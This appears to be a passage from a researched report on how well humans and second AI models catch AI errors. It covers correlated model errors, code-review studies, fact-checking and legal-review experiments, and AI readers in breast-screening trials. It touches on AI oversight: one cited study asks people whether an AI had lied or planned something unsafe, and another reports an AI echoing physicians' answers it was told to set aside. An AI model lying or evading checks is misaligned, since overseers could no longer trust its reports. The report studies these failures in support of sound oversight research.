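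These results all come from models judging fixed claims without reasoning first. Errors may be more correlated when one model checks text that another has written, but Gorbett and colleagues did not test this.

### Different models and outside references

Defenders of AI review reply that an organization can improve on asking two similar models for their opinions by using a different model as the reviewer and giving it something outside the AI's work to check against, such as a test, a specification or a source document. Zietsman (2026), in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, argues that AI code review needs both. A different model has different blind spots, but given only the code, it cannot check whether the code does what was intended.

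The evidence that using a different model is enough to improve review is mixed. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors. One Opus 4.6 review plus one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7% and missed 65 errors. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the difference could be due to chance. GPT-5.4 may therefore have helped because it was a better reviewer, not because it was a different model.

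The benefit of review also depends on which model writes the draft and which reviews it. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 repaired 26 failing drafts by GPT-5.5 and broke five working ones. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, it repaired three and broke 13. GPT-5.5 did nearly as well as Claude at reviewing GPT-5.5's drafts, with 21 repairs and six breakages, so most of the benefit of Claude's review came from a second look rather than from using a different model.

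Zietsman's experiments tested AI reviewers without an outside reference. Each experiment used five short programs with one planted bug each, and every reviewer examined each program five times. Claude caught all of the textbook bugs every time. It did worse on bugs that break a professional convention, and never noticed that a program used the wrong method for estimating interest rates between two dates. A panel of four AI tools then reviewed five more programs. One program swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jet and piston aircraft. Gemini caught this in all five attempts, but the other three tools never did, and Claude stated the swapped values as the correct rule. Another program broke a medical coding rule about which codes can serve as a patient's principal diagnosis. All four tools missed this in all 20 attempts, so choosing a different one of them would not have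 helped.

Automated tests based on a written specification caught every bug, but this was almost guaranteed because Zietsman wrote the tests for those particular bugs. The experiments don't include a fair comparison between AI reviewers with and without a specification, or a sample of naturally occurring bugs. Zietsman also argues, without testing these claims, that specifications now take so little effort that they can be written first, that automated tests should then check whether the code behaves correctly, and that AI reviewers should concentrate on design issues that nobody has written down.

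An outside reference is most independent when no model has to interpret it, as with a test that either passes or fails. A model does have to interpret a statute or a grading guide. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of AI judge on work graded against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of the other judge's confident errors. Two AIs that check an appeal against the same statute could likewise misread it in the same way.

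Tests also miss errors. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that 18.6% of 14,446 AI-written software fixes that had passed a benchmark's tests failed a stricter set. They then had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 fixes that had passed the original tests, 55 of which failed the stricter ones. The models could read the original problem report and run their own tests. Even at the highest effort setting in the study, each model accepted between 45% and 51% of those 55 fixes. The stricter standard is open to dispute, because for 32 of the 55 the problem report may not have required what the failing test checked.

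Zietsman acknowledges that if the specification is wrong, the tests will confirm the wrong thing. A human reviewer who relies on tests therefore has to judge whether they check for the right result. That may be a better use of her time than rereading code, but her independence depends on who wrote the specification. If the AI under review also wrote it, the code and the specification can contain the same misunderstanding.

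### How far the results carry over to people

The correlations between models don't measure how often a person makes the same mistakes as an AI. If two models share an error that any caseworker would spot, their correlation is a reason to keep the caseworker, but they might also share an error that she would miss.

Direct measurements suggest that a model's errors correlate less with people's errors than with another model's, but are still far from independent of people's. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including whether an AI had lied or planned something unsafe. The errors of two models, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini, had a correlation of 0.60. The correlation between either model's errors and those of a three-person majority vote was 0.41. The human majority was right on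 about 76% of the questions that Sonnet got right but only 36.7% of those it got wrong. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of fake images offered as legal evidence, found a wider gap. Correlations ranged from 0.66 to 0.84 between models and from 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model.

Code review offers indirect evidence that AI reviewers have more trouble with the bugs that people miss. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, found that the best AI reviewer caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the code was merged, but 64.2% of those that people discovered only later. The researchers collected the two groups of bugs in different ways, which may explain some of the difference.

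Telling a model to think differently from people seems to do little to make its errors differ from theirs. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tested this on forecasts. In 11 of 12 combinations of instructions and tasks, the model's errors still tended to go in the same direction as people's.

The correlation between a person's errors and a model's can also change once the person sees the model's work. On questions that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, the human majority's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% when Sonnet offered people three possible answers with reasons. Overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5% to 61.7%. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison does not prove that the assistance caused the drop.

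## Experiments with people who check AI output

Shi and colleagues could not tell whether the AI's help had caused people to miss more of its errors. Researchers can test this with an experiment that randomly assigns some people to receive the help and others to work without it.

### Three earlier studies and what followed them

In 2022, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua reported that recruiters tried harder when they worked with a weaker AI. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) says that more precise AI assessments reduced effort by nearly 40% in that experiment, enough to make the recruiters less accurate overall. Later experiments also found that people rely on AI, but the harm varied. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes participants who showed little bias when they chose job candidates alone, but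 followed a severely biased AI about 90% of the time. In their own experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found a much smaller drop in effort, which did not make better AI information harmful.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses occurred mainly in tasks where people made decisions, as reviewers do. Newer AI has not reversed this result. In ChatBench, workers with GPT-4o were less accurate than GPT-4o alone, and in most of the later experiments below, people with AI did at best slightly better than the AI alone.

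Also in 2024, OpenAI trained a model to write critiques of AI-written code for human reviewers. Reviewers with the critiques found more bugs than reviewers without them. The model alone found about as many bugs as reviewers using its critiques, but it also reported more problems that did not exist, so the reviewers mainly helped by removing false alarms. Developers have since used such models to do the reviewing themselves, including the Claude models that accepted about half of the faulty fixes in Shen and colleagues' test. Other researchers have left the decision to a person and built tools that show the evidence behind each AI recommendation.

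### A curve for human accuracy

There are many ways to divide decisions between people and an AI, and testing each one would take a separate experiment. Agarwal and colleagues looked for one measurement that would predict the results of all these experiments.

In their experiment, participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave each statement a probability x of being true. The researchers calibrated these ratings so that, for example, about 70% of the statements rated 70% were true. V(x) is the share of statements that people classify correctly when they see the rating x.

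Someone who simply follows the AI answers "true" when x is above one half and "false" when it is below, and is right with probability

max(x, 1 − x)

If V(x) is higher than this, a person who sees the rating should decide. If it is lower, people would do better to copy the AI, and an organization that cares only about accuracy should let the AI decide.

V also predicts how accurate people will be when the AI reveals less. Suppose the AI says only that a group of statements has a 57% chance of being true on average. If people respond only to that probability, they will be right with probability V(0.57). Under this assumption, the researchers can calculate accuracy for any policy by averaging V over the ratings people would see and using max(x, 1 − x) for the cases the AI decides.

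The first stage, in July 2024, measured the curve. Each of 1,501 participants judged 30 statements and saw the AI's rating every time. They could search the web, which the AI could not, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance at $20. They were right 73.5% of the time, and the AI was right 73.3% of the time.

Despite the near tie, the results differed greatly depending on the AI's rating. When the AI rated a statement at 50%, following it was no better than tossing a coin, but people were right 62% of the time. When the rating was below 33% or above 69%, people would have been more accurate if they had copied the AI.

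### Five policies

An experiment in September 2024 tested the predictions with 2,000 new participants. Each received 40 statements, eight under each of five policies. Under two of the policies, the AI decided the statements it was confident about, and participants judged only the rest.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
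| People decide everything and see one of three AI ratings | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the AI's exact rating | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest unaided | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see its rating | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

The times are averages over all statements, including those that no person saw. Every prediction was within 1.6 points of the result.

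Under the three-rating policy, participants learned only which of three groups a statement was in, with average probabilities of 24%, 57% and 81%. They did about as well with this as with exact ratings, so a simple signal can give people most of the information they are able to use.

GPT-4o alone was right 73.3% of the time. When people saw its ratings and made every decision, accuracy in the second stage was one percentage point lower. When they decided only the uncertain cases, accuracy was 1.6 points higher than GPT-4o's alone, and they spent less than half as much time as when they made every decision.

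Letting the AI decide alone when it is confident has a drawback that average accuracy doesn't show. If the AI rates a statement at 90% and decides it alone, it is wrong one time in ten, and no person checks the decision. The policy minimizes the total number of errors, counting a wrong "true" and a wrong "false" equally. An agency whose worst errors come from a confident AI may prefer to give up some overall accuracy to catch a few of them.

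### Why the AI's help added almost nothing

Once the AI was deciding the cases it was confident about, showing people its ratings on the others raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, a difference that could be due to chance. This is because the AI's ratings are most informative near zero or one, and the AI already decides those cases. The remaining statements are rated between roughly one third and two thirds, where people learn little from a rating and V is nearly flat.

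AI assistance helped more when people had to make every decision. In that case, seeing the ratings raised accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%. A law that requires a person to make every decision would therefore make AI assistance more useful, even though people would use the AI's most valuable information badly.

Conditions in this experiment were good for human judgment. When true and false statements were considered separately, the AI's ratings had a correlation of only 0.13 to 0.20 with those of unaided participants. Participants could also look things up, which the AI could not, so they had evidence it lacked. A benefits referee who reads the same file as the AI may not have that advantage.

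### Less effort and too much confidence

Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when it gave a rating of 50%. The rational workers in Huang and colleagues' model behave the same way. Across all statements, seeing the ratings reduced the use of outside sources from 69% of cases to 63%.

The lost effort did only modest harm. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how often a participant's own evidence, without the AI's, would have led to the right answer. For statements that the AI rated below 25%, that share fell by about 2.7 percentage points when people saw the rating. Across all statements, it barely changed.

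Overconfidence was a bigger problem. Participants were wrong about 29% of the statements they rated as certainly false and 16% of those they rated as certainly true. In log-odds, a rational person with two independent sources of evidence would give each a weight of 1. These participants gave the AI's rating a weight of 0.8 and their own evidence a weight of 1.6.

Correcting the weight participants gave their own evidence would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight they gave the AI's would have added only 0.1. A course that taught them to trust the AI would therefore have done little to improve their accuracy.

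Radiologists in an earlier experiment showed the opposite pattern, giving their own evidence a weight of 0.87, close to the rational value, and the AI's only 0.26. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to it. This explanation is a guess, and there is some evidence against it: Kong and colleagues estimated that trust was low among ChatBench's online workers, who were also not professionals.

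### A stronger AI in the same calculation

GPT-4o was a leading model in 2024. To see what a 2026 model would change, Agarwal and colleagues kept the human curve V and replaced the AI's ratings with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which could search the web. They used 5,000 of the statements and tested no new participants.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's rating | 74.1% | 83.0% |
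| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see its rating | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements left to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

Giving people the final say on every statement would raise accuracy by 0.8 points with GPT-4o but lower it by 3.4 points with Sol. People overrule a good AI too often, and this reduces accuracy more when the AI is more accurate.

Under the best policy, people would still judge 139 of every 1,000 statements, but they would get only about four more right. That would raise overall accuracy by about 0.4 percentage points, compared with 2.3 with GPT-4o. At 45 seconds per statement, each additional correct answer would take roughly 26 minutes of human time, up from about 15 with GPT-4o.

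These figures are uncertain for two reasons. First, when the researchers examined 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the answer key, they found that the key was wrong or ambiguous in 12. If that sample is typical, Sol makes far fewer real errors than the table implies, which leaves even less for a person to correct.

The second is the assumption that people would do as well on the statements Sol is uncertain about as they did on those GPT-4o was uncertain about. GPT-4o had no web access, so a quick search could settle many of its uncertain cases. If Sol is still uncertain after searching the web, a person with a search engine may not be able to settle the statement either. The second stage gave a hint of this. Unaided participants did better than predicted, probably because statements that are easy for the AI are also easier for people. The calculation may therefore overstate what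 people would add.

### A tool that helped law students check court cases

Fact-checkers in that experiment saw a number with no explanation. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that shows its evidence and got better results, reported in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*.

A court can issue a default judgment when the defendant does not respond. In Los Angeles debt collection cases, only 6% of defendants respond, so the court's review is often the only check on the creditor's claims. Staff have about four minutes to review each case, and the files average 55 pages. Worledge and colleagues examined 92 requests for judgment and found six with defects that should have led to rejection. The court had reviewed the requests without any AI and granted all 92.

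The tool reviews each case against seven legal requirements, such as whether the creditor sued in time. It first finds the relevant pages and copies quotes and tables from them. A program then looks for each quote in the original documents and discards any it cannot find. Finally, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 uses the remaining evidence to recommend "satisfied" or "not satisfied". The reviewer sees the recommendation, a short explanation and links to the cited passages, and makes the decision herself.

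The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly gave some of them access to the tool. Each student then reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. With the tool, average accuracy per requirement rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to 94%, and average time per requirement fell by 25.9%, from about 49 seconds to 37. On the requirement about the balance of the debt, students with the tool made 62% fewer errors.

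Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The published rates imply that students made about 165 wrong decisions on 1,428 requirements without the tool and about 90 with it. Of the 89 real defects, students without the tool missed 22 and students with it missed 14. The catch rate rose from 75% to 84%, but six of the eight additional catches involved a single requirement, whether the creditor had requested more than the original complaint allowed. With so few defects, the gain in the catch rate is much less certain than the gain in overall accuracy.

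Worledge and colleagues analyzed the tool's errors separately. Students who used the tool corrected most of its wrong recommendations, but they got those requirements right somewhat less often than students without it, so the recommendations misled some of them. The differences were small, and the gains from correct recommendations outweighed them. This analysis combines missed defects with false alarms, so it does not show how often students caught defects the tool had not flagged.

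The tool alone was about 93% accurate, so the people using it added about one percentage point, which could be due to chance. But a court that must have a person approve every judgment would save a quarter of the reviewing time and make fewer mistakes by using the tool. The tool may compare even more favorably with current practice, because the students without it had a checklist and more than twice as much time as court staff.

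The time savings were generally largest where students had to search many pages for a specific fact. Checking a quoted date is much faster than finding it. Worledge and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with 206 law students in which highlighting passages in legal complaints cut reading time by 30% without a measurable loss of quality, while AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality. The results of both experiments fit the prediction from Kong and colleagues' model that listing the evidence can help a reviewer more than giving only a verdict.

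### Help on the cases where the AI is least sure

If people should judge only the uncertain cases, help matters most on those cases. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested such help in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and more than 420 online participants. The 1,886 questions covered general knowledge, long documents, difficult science and detecting deception.

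A majority vote of participants working without help was right on 49.9% of the test questions, while the AI was right on 68.9%. The human majority was right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so a method that always chose the correct answer when either had it would reach about 78%. The best method in the study, which chose between them by their stated confidence, reached 69.3%.

The researchers then took the questions on which the AI was least confident and showed participants its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Participants' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own 37.7%. But the gain depended on whether the AI's top answer was right.

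| | Gain from seeing the AI's two answers | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the AI got right | 17.4 points | 0.006 |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 5.3 points | 0.213 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the help had no effect. The second result rests on only about 76 questions, so it is compatible with either no gain or a modest one. Participants tended to fixate on the AI's first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct. On tedious questions, some used a suggestion as a shortcut instead of checking it.

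The second row matters more for a reviewer because only it shows whether help makes people better at correcting the AI. The first row shows people adopting correct answers that the AI would have given without them. Shi and colleagues found that accuracy fell on questions the AI got wrong when people received three possible answers. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, people who saw a wrong AI suggestion also made more errors than people who saw none.

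This weaker result is compatible with Worledge and colleagues' success. The law students could check a recommendation by opening the cited page. A participant who sees two explanations of a graduate-level science question may have no practical way to tell which is right, and so may choose the more persuasive one.

Xu and colleagues also tried breaking questions into smaller parts and asking people only about the parts where the AI's confidence was low. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on questions that required a web search, but it did not help people detect deception. The AI divided a conversation about gardening into questions about gardening, so nobody was asked whether the speaker was hiding something. An AI that selects what reviewers look at can leave out the most important question.

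On the deception questions, the AI's confidence did not predict whether it was right. The best policy in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment depends on such a prediction, because it sends people only the cases in which the AI has low confidence. When confidence is unrelated to accuracy, this policy sends people an almost random sample of cases and lets through the AI's errors in the rest.

These participants were not experts, and specialists might correct the AI more often. The study was also far too small to confirm a 0.4-point advantage over the AI alone.

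### When disagreeing takes an extra step

Small features of the task can also affect what people correct. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 online participants ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a figure supposedly extracted by an AI, and participants had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

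The researchers varied three things at random. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. Some participants only had to mark an error, while others also had to type the correct figure. Half could earn a £0.75 bonus if they were among the most accurate tenth. They then measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong suggestion.

Three early errors in a row did not measurably change how people treated later suggestions. This casts doubt on the hope that reviewers will learn how reliable an AI is as they work. Some participants may never have noticed the early errors, and so had nothing to learn from. Or they may have judged each table afresh, as an employer would want.

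Participants who had to enter the correct figure marked fewer suggestions as wrong. They accepted more errors but also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics. An organization that tracked only accuracy would conclude that the extra step was harmless, even though it led people to miss more errors. Beck and colleagues suggest having one person look for errors and another fix them.

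In Nevada's appeals, signing the AI's draft takes a moment, while rewriting a ruling can take hours. That is a much larger difference in effort than in the experiment, where correcting the AI meant typing one number. The experiment doesn't show how the effect grows with the size of the task, but it gives a reason to make rejecting the AI's output as easy as approving it.

The bonus had no clear effect. This is weak evidence against the economic models in which pay determines effort, because the bonus was small and only one in ten participants could win it.

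Participants' attitudes toward AI predicted their performance better than age, sex or ethnicity. About 1,200 of them had answered a survey about AI a week earlier. Those with more negative views caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct suggestions. Participants who had not taken the survey performed like the more enthusiastic ones. These findings are correlations, so they do not show that making reviewers more skeptical would improve their performance.

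Participants caught 82% of misspelled or invented figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to recognize. Reviewers may therefore be reliable at catching an AI's surface errors but poor at catching those that take subject knowledge to spot. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so they could not say how many of these errors people would have caught alone.

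### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

One way to protect a reviewer's independence is to have her record a verdict before she sees the AI's. Researchers often use the same order to measure reliance on advice. In this "judge-advisor" design, people answer, receive advice and answer again, and the change between the two answers measures how much they relied on the advice. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes the design as widely adopted in research on people and AI, and ChatBench's data have the same form. Such experiments may underestimate the harm AI advice does in workplaces where the AI's answer comes first, because every participant has had to think about the case before seeing the advice.

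The most direct comparison of the two orders comes from medicine. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 physicians written cases based on real patients. One group saw an analysis from a customized GPT-4 before giving their own. The other answered first, then submitted their answers to the AI and received its analysis and a comparison of the two.

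| | AI first | Physician first |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 85% | 82% |
| Time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |
| Time among those who followed the instructions | 631 seconds | 723 seconds |

Physicians scored 75% before they had any help. Neither the difference in overall scores nor the 57-second difference was statistically significant. The 92-second difference in the last row (15% more time) was significant, but the researchers calculated it after the trial by excluding six people, all from one group, so the groups were no longer strictly random.

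The physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who judged first. This is evidence against judging first, at least with an AI that scored 87% by itself. When an assistant is usually right, anything that makes people hold on to their own answers will tend to lower their scores. The reason to ask for an independent verdict is to catch the AI's errors, and the scores don't measure which group did that better.

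The trial also revealed a flaw in the procedure. The AI had instructions to analyze each case before considering the physician's answer, but the text it received already included that answer. In a sample of cases from the physician-first group, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had not seen the physician's answers. The physicians had judged independently, but the AI then partly repeated their opinions back to them. An organization that wants two independent opinions has to keep each reviewer, human or AI, from seeing the other's opinion until both are complete.

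*Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis of studies on finding lung nodules in CT scans, compared reading times for two ways of using the software. When radiologists read the scan before seeing the software's marks, they took an average of about 78 seconds longer per case than without the software. When they saw the marks from the start, they took about 11 seconds less. Neither average difference was statistically significant. Still, reading the scan first would be expected to take longer, because the radiologist does the whole job unaided and then checks the software's marks.

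Recording a verdict before seeing the AI's answer may make that verdict harder to change. In an exploratory analysis of 27 people, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that each additional point of confidence in the first answer, on a five-point scale, reduced the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 42%. This helps reviewers keep correct answers, but people as overconfident as Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checkers would also keep many wrong ones.

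Agarwal and colleagues estimated what a system could gain by collecting people's judgments and combining them statistically with the AI's ratings. The best combination was right 75.3% of the time, hardly better than the 74.9% from letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about. This suggests that combining the two opinions better would add little. However, participants could see the AI's rating when they gave these judgments, so the estimate doesn't test what would happen if people judged first.

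In these comparisons, having reviewers judge each case before seeing the AI's output added between zero and 90 seconds per case and showed no gain in average accuracy. An agency would have to justify the extra time by the additional AI errors that reviewers catch, which none of the comparisons measured.

### What short online tasks cannot show

The median participant in the first stage of Agarwal and colleagues' experiment finished in 44 minutes, and Beck and colleagues' participants checked ten tables. These sessions were too short for anyone to lose a skill through lack of practice or get used to an assistant that is nearly always right. Beck and colleagues note that typing corrections might become more burdensome as a task goes on. The law students worked for four hours, and Worledge and colleagues warn that reliance could grow or shrink over weeks and months. They plan a year-long study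 with the Los Angeles court.

Errors are also much more common in experiments than in most workplaces. GPT-4o was wrong on 27% of Agarwal and colleagues' statements, and four of the last seven suggestions in *Bias in the Loop* were wrong. The models of effort predict that people check less as errors become rarer, so these experiments probably overstate how carefully a reviewer would check an AI that errs 1% of the time.

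Such an AI would be hard to test with the same methods. To estimate a catch rate to within five percentage points, researchers need about 385 errors. If the AI errs in 1% of cases, that requires 38,500 reviews, or more than 960 participants with 40 cases each. About two thirds of these participants would never see an error, and none would have time to learn how rare errors are. A better test would follow fewer people for much longer.

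Participants in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment also learned the correct answer after every statement. A benefits referee rarely finds out whether a ruling was right unless somebody appeals, so she has far less chance to discover that she trusts the AI too much or too little. The fact-checkers also had no supervisor counting their cases and no backlog of claimants waiting for money. They were paid for each correct answer, so they had no reason to approve a doubtful one to get through a queue.

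## Breast screening: trials of AI in a two-reader system

Breast screening has several features that the short online experiments lacked. The reviewers are professionals who read thousands of scans a year, fewer than one scan in 100 leads to a cancer diagnosis, and years of follow-up reveal many of the cancers that readers missed. Many programs also have two people read every scan, so researchers can replace one of them with an AI and measure what changes.

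### Double reading and arbitration

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. In double reading, two trained readers each examine it and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. European guidelines recommend double reading, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026). If the two disagree, the case goes to arbitration, in which a third expert or a panel makes the final decision. Some centers also arbitrate cases that both readers want to recall, but no center arbitrates cases that both have cleared.

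Independent reading is therefore part of the procedure, but it is expensive, and readers are scarce. The UK has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, and forecasters expect the gap to reach 40% by 2028.

Screening programs can also count many of their errors by tracking interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a cleared scan and the woman's next screening. Not all of these are reading errors, though. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the scans of 119 women with interval cancers and found no sign of cancer in 82 cases (69%), even in hindsight.

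### The MASAI trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading supported by Transpara, an AI that gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) describes the rest of the trial.

| Risk score | Human readers | AI marks suspicious areas |
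|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | No |
| 8 or 9 | One | Yes |
| 10 | Two | Yes |

Radiologists also recalled women in the top 1% of risk unless the AI had raised an obvious false alarm. The AI sorted the queue and flagged suspected errors, but it never cleared a scan without a human reader.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the whole screening system finds, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it correctly clears.

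| | With AI support | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI also reduced the number of readings by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. That leaves about 1.12 readings per scan, so no more than about one scan in eight had a second reader.

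The difference in interval cancers, 82 compared with 93, could easily be due to chance. Gommers and colleagues aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20% and narrowly succeeded, since the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant.

Most of that improvement came from finding more cancers at screening, not from fewer interval cancers. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without it. Random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers, yet the AI group had 76 more detections and only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably have been found at a later screening, or possibly never. Finding a cancer early can save a life, but it can also lead to unnecessary treatment, and the trial's two years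 of follow-up cannot show how often each happened.

Even so, MASAI is the strongest evidence that assisted review can save labor and improve results. The trial randomly assigned real patients and counted the cancers that readers missed as well as those they found. AI-assisted screening found more cancers with no more false alarms, using little more than half as many readings. It kept two readers for the scans most likely to show cancer and saved labor on the others, much as advocates of AI assistance recommend allocating scarce attention.

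### What MASAI does not isolate

In the AI group, AI both sorted the scans and marked them, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from each. Two readers with AI marks on every scan might have found still more cancers. No group had its scans read by AI alone, so the human readers' contribution is unknown.

The unflagged catch rate is also missing. Its closest equivalent would be the share of cancers scored below 10 that the single reader found, but the main results combine all scores. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) suggests roughly how many such cancers there may be. In a set of past scans, the version of Transpara that MASAI used gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers and 45.0% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rules, only one reader would have read the scans for the remaining cancers.

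A newer version of the AI raised the figure for cancers that screening had already caught to 93.5%, but the figure for cancers that screening had missed stayed almost the same, at 44.5%. A screening program that judged the update by its agreement with past diagnoses would therefore overestimate how much the update adds to what human readers find.

ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, separated the readers' roles more clearly. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that the study used AI as an independent reader of 55,581 scans and that the radiologists could not see its results when they read. Sossavi, Roy and Molière give the results for different combinations of initial readers.

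| Initial readers | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4.50 | 2.93% |
| AI only | 4.43 | 1.55% |
| One radiologist and AI | 4.70 | 2.80% |
| Two radiologists and AI | 4.84 | 3.1% |

Screening with a radiologist and the AI as initial readers found 0.27 more cancers per 1,000 women than screening with the AI as the only initial reader. That is about one additional cancer, and about 46 additional recalls, for every 3,700 scans the radiologist read. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the value of finding a cancer early, which is high, and on the harm of a false alarm. In the last row, the AI added an independent opinion instead of replacing one. This arrangement found the most cancers but saved no reading time.

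MASAI recruited for less than two years, so it also cannot show whether readers lose skill after using AI for longer, as research on colonoscopy suggests they might.

### AI as the second reader in the NHS

Readers in MASAI could see the AI's marks on the riskiest scans. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested a design that keeps the first two opinions separate. They took the records of 50,000 women from two London centers of England's National Health Service (NHS) and replaced the second reader's decision with a Google AI's. The first reader's recorded decision had been made years earlier, without AI.

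The researchers then had 22 experienced readers, working in pairs, arbitrate 8,732 cases. Some were disagreements or recalls from the original two human readers, and others were disagreements or recalls from the first reader and the AI. Earlier studies had mostly simulated this step by assuming what an arbitrator would decide.

After arbitration, sensitivity was 49.2% with the AI and 48.0% with two human readers, and specificity was 96.8% with the AI and 96.5% without it. Both results with the AI met the study's standard for being no worse than two human readers. The sensitivities are much lower than MASAI's because Warren and colleagues counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including those found at the next screening three years later.

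Replacing the second reader with AI halved the number of initial human readings for the scans that the AI could process. The AI could not process 8.7% of all scans, for example because the woman had breast implants. These would still need two human readers, so the overall reduction is 46%. But the AI disagreed with the first reader more often than a second person had, and each center had its own rule for arbitration.

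| | Center 1 | Center 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that go to arbitration | Disagreements | All proposed recalls |
| Arbitrations with two human readers | 891 | 2,558 |
| Arbitrations with AI as second reader | 2,158 | 3,125 |
| Increase | 142% | 22% |

The same AI therefore created far more additional work at the center that had previously arbitrated little.

### How the saving depends on arbitration

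Warren and colleagues estimate that the AI would reduce reading time by 40%. Citing a 2005 study, they assume that an arbitration takes as much reader time as five readings. The AI saved 45,602 readings but added 1,834 arbitrations, which would take as much time as 9,170 readings. The net saving of 36,432 readings is 40% of the 91,204 the human readers had done.

However, the human readers' cases had also required 3,449 arbitrations. The saving falls to about 34% if the original total includes the time for those, and to about 31% if the total also includes the initial readings of the scans the AI could not process.

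The assumption about arbitration matters more. The next table uses the study's counts, includes the original arbitrations and excludes the scans the AI could not process.

| Time per arbitration, in single readings | Saving at center 1 | Saving at center 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 46% |
| 5 | 33% | 34% |
| 10 | 19% | 24% |
| 20 | −4% | 12% |

The saving disappears at center 1 if an arbitration takes as long as about 18 readings, and at center 2 if it takes as long as about 40. If a center's arbitrators are more senior than its initial readers, the financial saving could disappear even with shorter arbitrations, because the arbitrators' time costs more. Warren and colleagues did not do a full cost analysis, which would also have to include the price of the AI.

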